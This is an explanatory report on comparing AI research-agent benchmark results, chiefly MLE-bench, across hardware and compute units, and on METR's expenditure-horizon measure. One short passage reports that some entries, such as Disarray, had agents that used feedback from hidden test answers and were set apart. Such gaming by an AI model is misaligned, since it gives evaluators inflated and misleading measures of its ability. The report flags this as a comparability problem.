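*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research and development.

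Neither case shows that agents can run such research alone. Mirendil's researcher chose the direction, checked the results and stepped in at important decisions, and Anthropic has a large research staff. InnovationEval removed that human guidance and the agents did badly, even with thousands of GPU-hours. A company would need to read both the engineering results and InnovationEval to avoid expecting too much of unsupervised agents or too little of agents working under a good researcher.

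An agent's failures on small machines may predict its large-scale results better than its successes do, provided that the agent's skill was the limit. An agent that can't get a published method to work in 3,000 GPU-hours is unlikely to manage it on a cluster where each mistake wastes more compute. A failure caused by too little memory or time predicts much less, because the cluster would remove the cause.

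## How can results obtained on different hardware be compared?

The MLE-bench leaderboard mixes results from many kinds of hardware, since Chan and colleagues recommend their standard machine but don't require it. A February 2026 version of the leaderboard has a column for running time but none for hardware, which submitters describe in a separate file.

In March 2026 a user argued in the project's issue tracker that the 28 entries in the main table weren't comparable. The maintainers had just moved two others to a separate table because their agents used feedback from the hidden test answers. In the published code and papers for the remaining entries, the user found hardware ranging from one V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, to two H100s, and time limits from 12 to 36 hours. Some agents had 12 processor cores and others 64. Some also searched the web for winning solutions or came with a list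 of recommended models. The user asked for a hardware column beside the scores.

The MLE-bench maintainers had paused new submissions by 24 April, according to warlockee (2026) in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*. BenMyoung was waiting for them to publish new criteria in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*. Neither thread explains the pause, so it may have been unrelated to hardware.

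The complaint's speed ratios are inconsistent. The user put an H100 at 3.4 times the speed of an A100, and two H100s at up to seven times the speed of a V100. NVIDIA rates the V100 at 125 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, the A100 at 312 and the H100 at about 989, all without sparsity. By those ratings, the first ratio is about 3.2, close to the user's figure, but the second is nearly 16. The user may have compared two H100s with an A100 by mistake, since doubling 3.4 gives roughly seven. However, two H100s do have about seven times the memory bandwidth of a V100, so seven is a reasonable estimate for work limited by bandwidth.

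### The highest scores and their hardware

The best recent results appear in papers rather than on the leaderboard. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score, 80.0%, from a single pass through the 75 competitions. HMA, the system in *Humanize MLE Agents*, alternates two agents on the same files and scored 78.2%. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports one run with 24 hours per competition and one with 48. The table also includes some older entries for comparison.

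| Agent | Medal rate | Hardware and time for each competition |
|---|---|---|
| Praxist | 80.0% | Shared pool of H100s, up to eight experiments at once |
| HMA | 78.2% | One A10, 6 hours |
| Disarray (used feedback from the test answers) | 77.8% | One A100, 24 hours |
| Pro² Agent | 76.0% | One A100, 48 hours |
| Pro² Agent | 70.7% | One A100, 24 hours |
| ScienceFlow | 70.2% | Up to two GPUs, 24 hours |
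| MARS+ | 62.7% | Two H100s, 24 hours |
| MLEvolve | 61.3% | One H200, 12 hours |
| R&D-Agent with GPT-5 | 35.1% | One V100, 12 hours |

Hardware doesn't determine this ranking. At peak speed, MARS+ could do 63 times as much arithmetic per competition as HMA, but it scored 15.5 points lower. HMA had newer language models, which can make a large difference. On a subset of 16 competitions, *Humanize MLE Agents* reports that replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash raised the medal rate from 16.7% to 77.1%, with the same scaffold and the same six hours.

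Knowledge built into a scaffold may also affect scores substantially. The HMA researchers ran ScienceFlow's scaffold on those 16 competitions with V4-Flash and no task-specific starting knowledge, and it won medals in only 25.0%. The subset may be harder than the full benchmark, so the drop from 70.2% may not be due entirely to removing that knowledge. But adjusting the leaderboard for hardware alone would still mean comparing very different systems.

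### One pair of entries in four units

MARS+ and MLEvolve are easy to compare because both mainly use Gemini 3 Pro. Their scores differ by 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.5, so they are effectively tied. The amounts below are the most each could spend on one competition at Spheron's March 2026 prices.

| Unit | MARS+ | MLEvolve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 24 hours | 12 hours | 2.0 |
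| GPU-hours | 48 | 12 | 4.0 |
| Peak 16-bit operations | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 4.0 |
| GPU rental | $120 | $54 | 2.2 |

MLEvolve got its score with less on every measure, but whether it was twice or four times as economical depends on the unit.

**Wall-clock time** matters most to someone waiting for a result. *ScienceFlow* uses it because hardware varies so much between systems, but it doesn't account for how many GPUs were working. Even "one GPU" can mean different amounts of compute. In *DataMaster* (2026), four competitions share each H20, so each would get about six GPU-hours a day if they shared it evenly.

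**GPU-hours** account for the number of GPUs but not their type, so an hour on an A10 counts the same as an hour on an H200. AIRA2 and CobraAgent scored about the same with 24 GPU-hours each, but AIRA2 used H200s, while BenMyoung lists an A100 and a much smaller RTX 4060 for CobraAgent. Judged by peak speed, an H200 does about three times as much computation in an hour as an A100.

An agent can also use far less hardware than its limit allows. In the per-competition results in *ScienceFlow*, the agent used two GPUs for only six of the 75 competitions, one for 61 and none for eight. If it held those GPUs for the full 24 hours each time, one pass through all the competitions would take 1,752 GPU-hours, less than half of the 3,600 that its limit allowed.

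Evaluators don't all count the same GPUs, either. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up AI software, includes the GPUs that judge the agent's work and those that serve any models it needs:

GPU-hours = time limit in hours × (GPUs for the agent's work + GPUs for judging + GPUs for serving)

Its 150 main runs had a budget of 11,376 GPU-hours, of which 4,320 were for the agents' own work and the rest were for judging and serving. A benchmark that counted only the agents' work would report 62% fewer GPU-hours for the same runs.

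**Peak operations** correct for a chip's theoretical speed but not its memory. By this measure, enough hours on an A10 equal an hour on an H200, even for a model that doesn't fit on an A10. MLEvolve could run a 100 GB training job on its single GPU, while MARS+, which had more memory in total, would have had to split that job across two GPUs. Peak operations also count idle GPUs as running at full speed and leave out CPUs, although MARS+ had more than twice as many CPU cores as MLEvolve.

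Cost in **dollars** reflects all of these things to some extent, because memory, bandwidth and processor cores all add to the rent, as does idle time if the agent holds the GPU throughout. But prices change. An agent called PiEvolve matched MLEvolve's 61.3% using one H100 for 24 hours. That costs $60 at Spheron's $2.50 an hour, slightly more than MLEvolve's H200, but $48 at the $2 that SkyPilot assumed, which is slightly less. A study that reports only dollars will be hard to interpret in two years, but if it also gives the chips and hours, readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

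The price of GPU rental also leaves out the cost of the agent's tokens. Li and colleagues spent $3,054 on language models for all 75 competitions, or about $41 each. Their own run of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 won medals in 73.3% of competitions and cost $38,370, or about $512 each, which is more than eight times the price of an H100 for a day. No competition in *ScienceFlow* cost more than $5 in tokens, but that figure counts only spending up to the first medal. An agent can't see when it has won a medal, so a user would also have to pay for the rest of the run. Brilliantov and colleagues found that hardware made up most of their total cost, so a cost comparison should include both hardware and tokens.

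### Measuring the old result again

Evaluators can avoid choosing a unit by running both agents on the same machine, as Li and colleagues tried to do with Claude Code. Chen and colleagues instead place published results side by side "under their native settings", which is much cheaper but does not remove the hardware differences. On tasks with a known answer, ComputeWise avoids the problem by comparing the agent's time with that of a careful schedule on the same GPUs. Terminal-Bench's maintainers enforce equal conditions more strictly. In 2025 they replaced a score that appeared to be the highest with a footnote because the submitters had changed the time limits.

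The NanoGPT speedrun, which scores code by its running time, adjusts for hardware differences by running the existing record's code and the new code on the same machine. In one case, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on a contestant's machine. The contestant's improved code took 86.22 seconds. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second gain from the official record, making the new record 85.58 seconds.

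Subtracting seconds works here because the machines are nearly identical. On a machine half as fast, the same improvement would save about twice as many seconds, so a percentage would be fairer.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that puts tokens, experiments and human labour on one scale. It is the budget at which an agent improves a result as much as people would with the same money. The measure assumes that agents progress quickly at first but run out of improvements sooner than people do. If so, an agent achieves more than people on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it.

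Measuring the horizon takes a curve of the agent's gains against its spending, and an estimate of what people charge for the same gains. If people need *c* dollars for each 1% improvement, the horizon *H* is where:

agent's percentage gain after spending *H* = *H* ÷ *c*

METR tried this on the original NanoGPT speedrun, which is scored by training time on eight H100s, whereas Prime Intellect's version is scored by the number of steps. METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours of work for a combined gain of 9.8%. It also had a language model estimate the work behind every record, and used the interviews to correct those estimates. The result was about 16 hours of work per 1% gain, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

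METR left out the contributors' own computing costs, which were small. One contributor had spent about $3,000 on GPUs across 18 records. One of the two said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

METR ran six models starting from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, giving each continuous access to four nodes of eight H100s. A run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including tokens, and experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. In earlier runs with a single node, agents waited longer between experiments and spent money on tokens about half as fast. METR also had the impression that the larger allowance made the agents' experiments slightly more ambitious, but it didn't test this formally.

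To rule out lucky timings, METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvements, so their horizons are zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, far below the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the speedrun.

The result depends heavily on the estimated price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
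|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR considers the models' ranking roughly stable, though these two swap places in the first row. The $14,400 is also more than the agent was allowed to spend, so using that figure means assuming that Opus would have found nothing further.

### Would a more efficient scaffold change the horizon?

METR thinks its scaffold was wasteful, since agents with 32 GPUs always available ran many experiments they probably didn't need. But it argues that a cheaper scaffold would barely change the horizon, because the agents' curves rise early and then flatten. Making each improvement cheaper would move the curve to the left, but the human line would still cross the flat part at nearly the same height.

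The numbers in the table support this at $2,500 per 1%. By these numbers, Opus had gained 1.32% when it had spent $3,300, and 1.44% by the end. If every experiment had been free, the human line would have reached 1.44% at $3,600, only $300 more.

The argument fails if human work costs less. At $1,000 per 1% improvement, the human line overtakes Opus at $120, while the agent's curve is still rising. A much more efficient scaffold could then raise this crossover point, the horizon, twelvefold to as much as $1,440. METR calls its estimate of the human cost highly uncertain, so the claim about scaffolds is uncertain too. That claim also assumes that an agent with money left over wouldn't use it to find a new kind of improvement.

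METR states several other limits:

- The horizon covers agents working alone, and people with AI help may do better than either.
- It needs problems where progress comes steadily. With rare breakthroughs, both curves are hard to estimate.
- An agent looks worse if other agents have already found the easy improvements. At least one earlier record was AI-generated.
- An agent may remember later records from its training. METR discarded runs from a 2024 starting point for this reason.
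- The developer may have trained the model on this very problem. METR says in one place that this would make the horizon too short, and in another that it would overstate the agent's ability.

Some of the gains may also be of little use. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted the changes that produced about 60% of Opus's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

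The horizon only makes sense while an agent's returns diminish faster than people's. This may already have stopped being true in FrontierML, where Claude Opus 5.5 was catching up with the human researcher as the budget grew. If their curves ever crossed, the agent would be better value above the crossing point, whereas METR's definition assumes the human would be.

### Reporting a curve

A curve of score against compute lets readers compare two agents at any budget both reached. PiEvolve and MLEvolve both scored 61.3%, but PiEvolve took 24 hours and MLEvolve took 12. With 12 hours, PiEvolve scored 52.0%, about nine points lower than MLEvolve, although the two ran on different chips. Chen and colleagues' agent scored 76.0% and ScienceFlow scored 70.2%, but the two are level when each has 24 hours.

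The ranking can also change during a run. Brilliantov and colleagues plotted four agents over time and found that all of them improved quickly at first and levelled off after about 5 to 10 hours. One, AiScientist, was generally behind until it caught up in roughly the last four hours, so a shorter limit would have made it look worse. *Infrathon* deals with this by ranking its agents at every fraction of the time budget instead of only at the end.

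Evaluators can plot scores over time with almost no extra effort if they grade saved work afterwards, as in the 2024 MLE-bench runs. *ScienceFlow* used its logs in this way to show that 35 of the 75 competitions had produced a medal by hour four in at least one run, and 54 by hour 24. But a score at hour six of a 24-hour run isn't equivalent to a score from a six-hour run. An agent with a 24-hour limit may start a ten-hour training job and have little to submit at hour six, whereas it would have chosen a smaller model under a shorter limit.

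Many curves of score over time also overstate the agent's performance. Brilliantov et al. and *Infrathon* both plot the best test score so far, which can never fall. An agent's real results can fall over time, as GPT-4o's medal count on MLE-bench sometimes did. Plotting the score of the solution the agent would have submitted at each hour avoids this problem.

Evaluators need new runs to learn how more GPUs would affect scores, and these quickly become expensive. Three passes through PostTrainBench, with one GPU and a ten-hour limit, take up to 840 GPU-hours, or $2,100 at $2.50 an hour. Repeating them with two, four and eight GPUs would bring the total to 12,600 GPU-hours and $31,500. Smaller allowances are much cheaper to test. Adding three passes with a five-hour limit and three with a two-and-a-half-hour limit would bring the total to 1,470 GPU-hours, or about $3,700. If the score is still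 rising between five and ten hours, a longer run is probably worth paying for.
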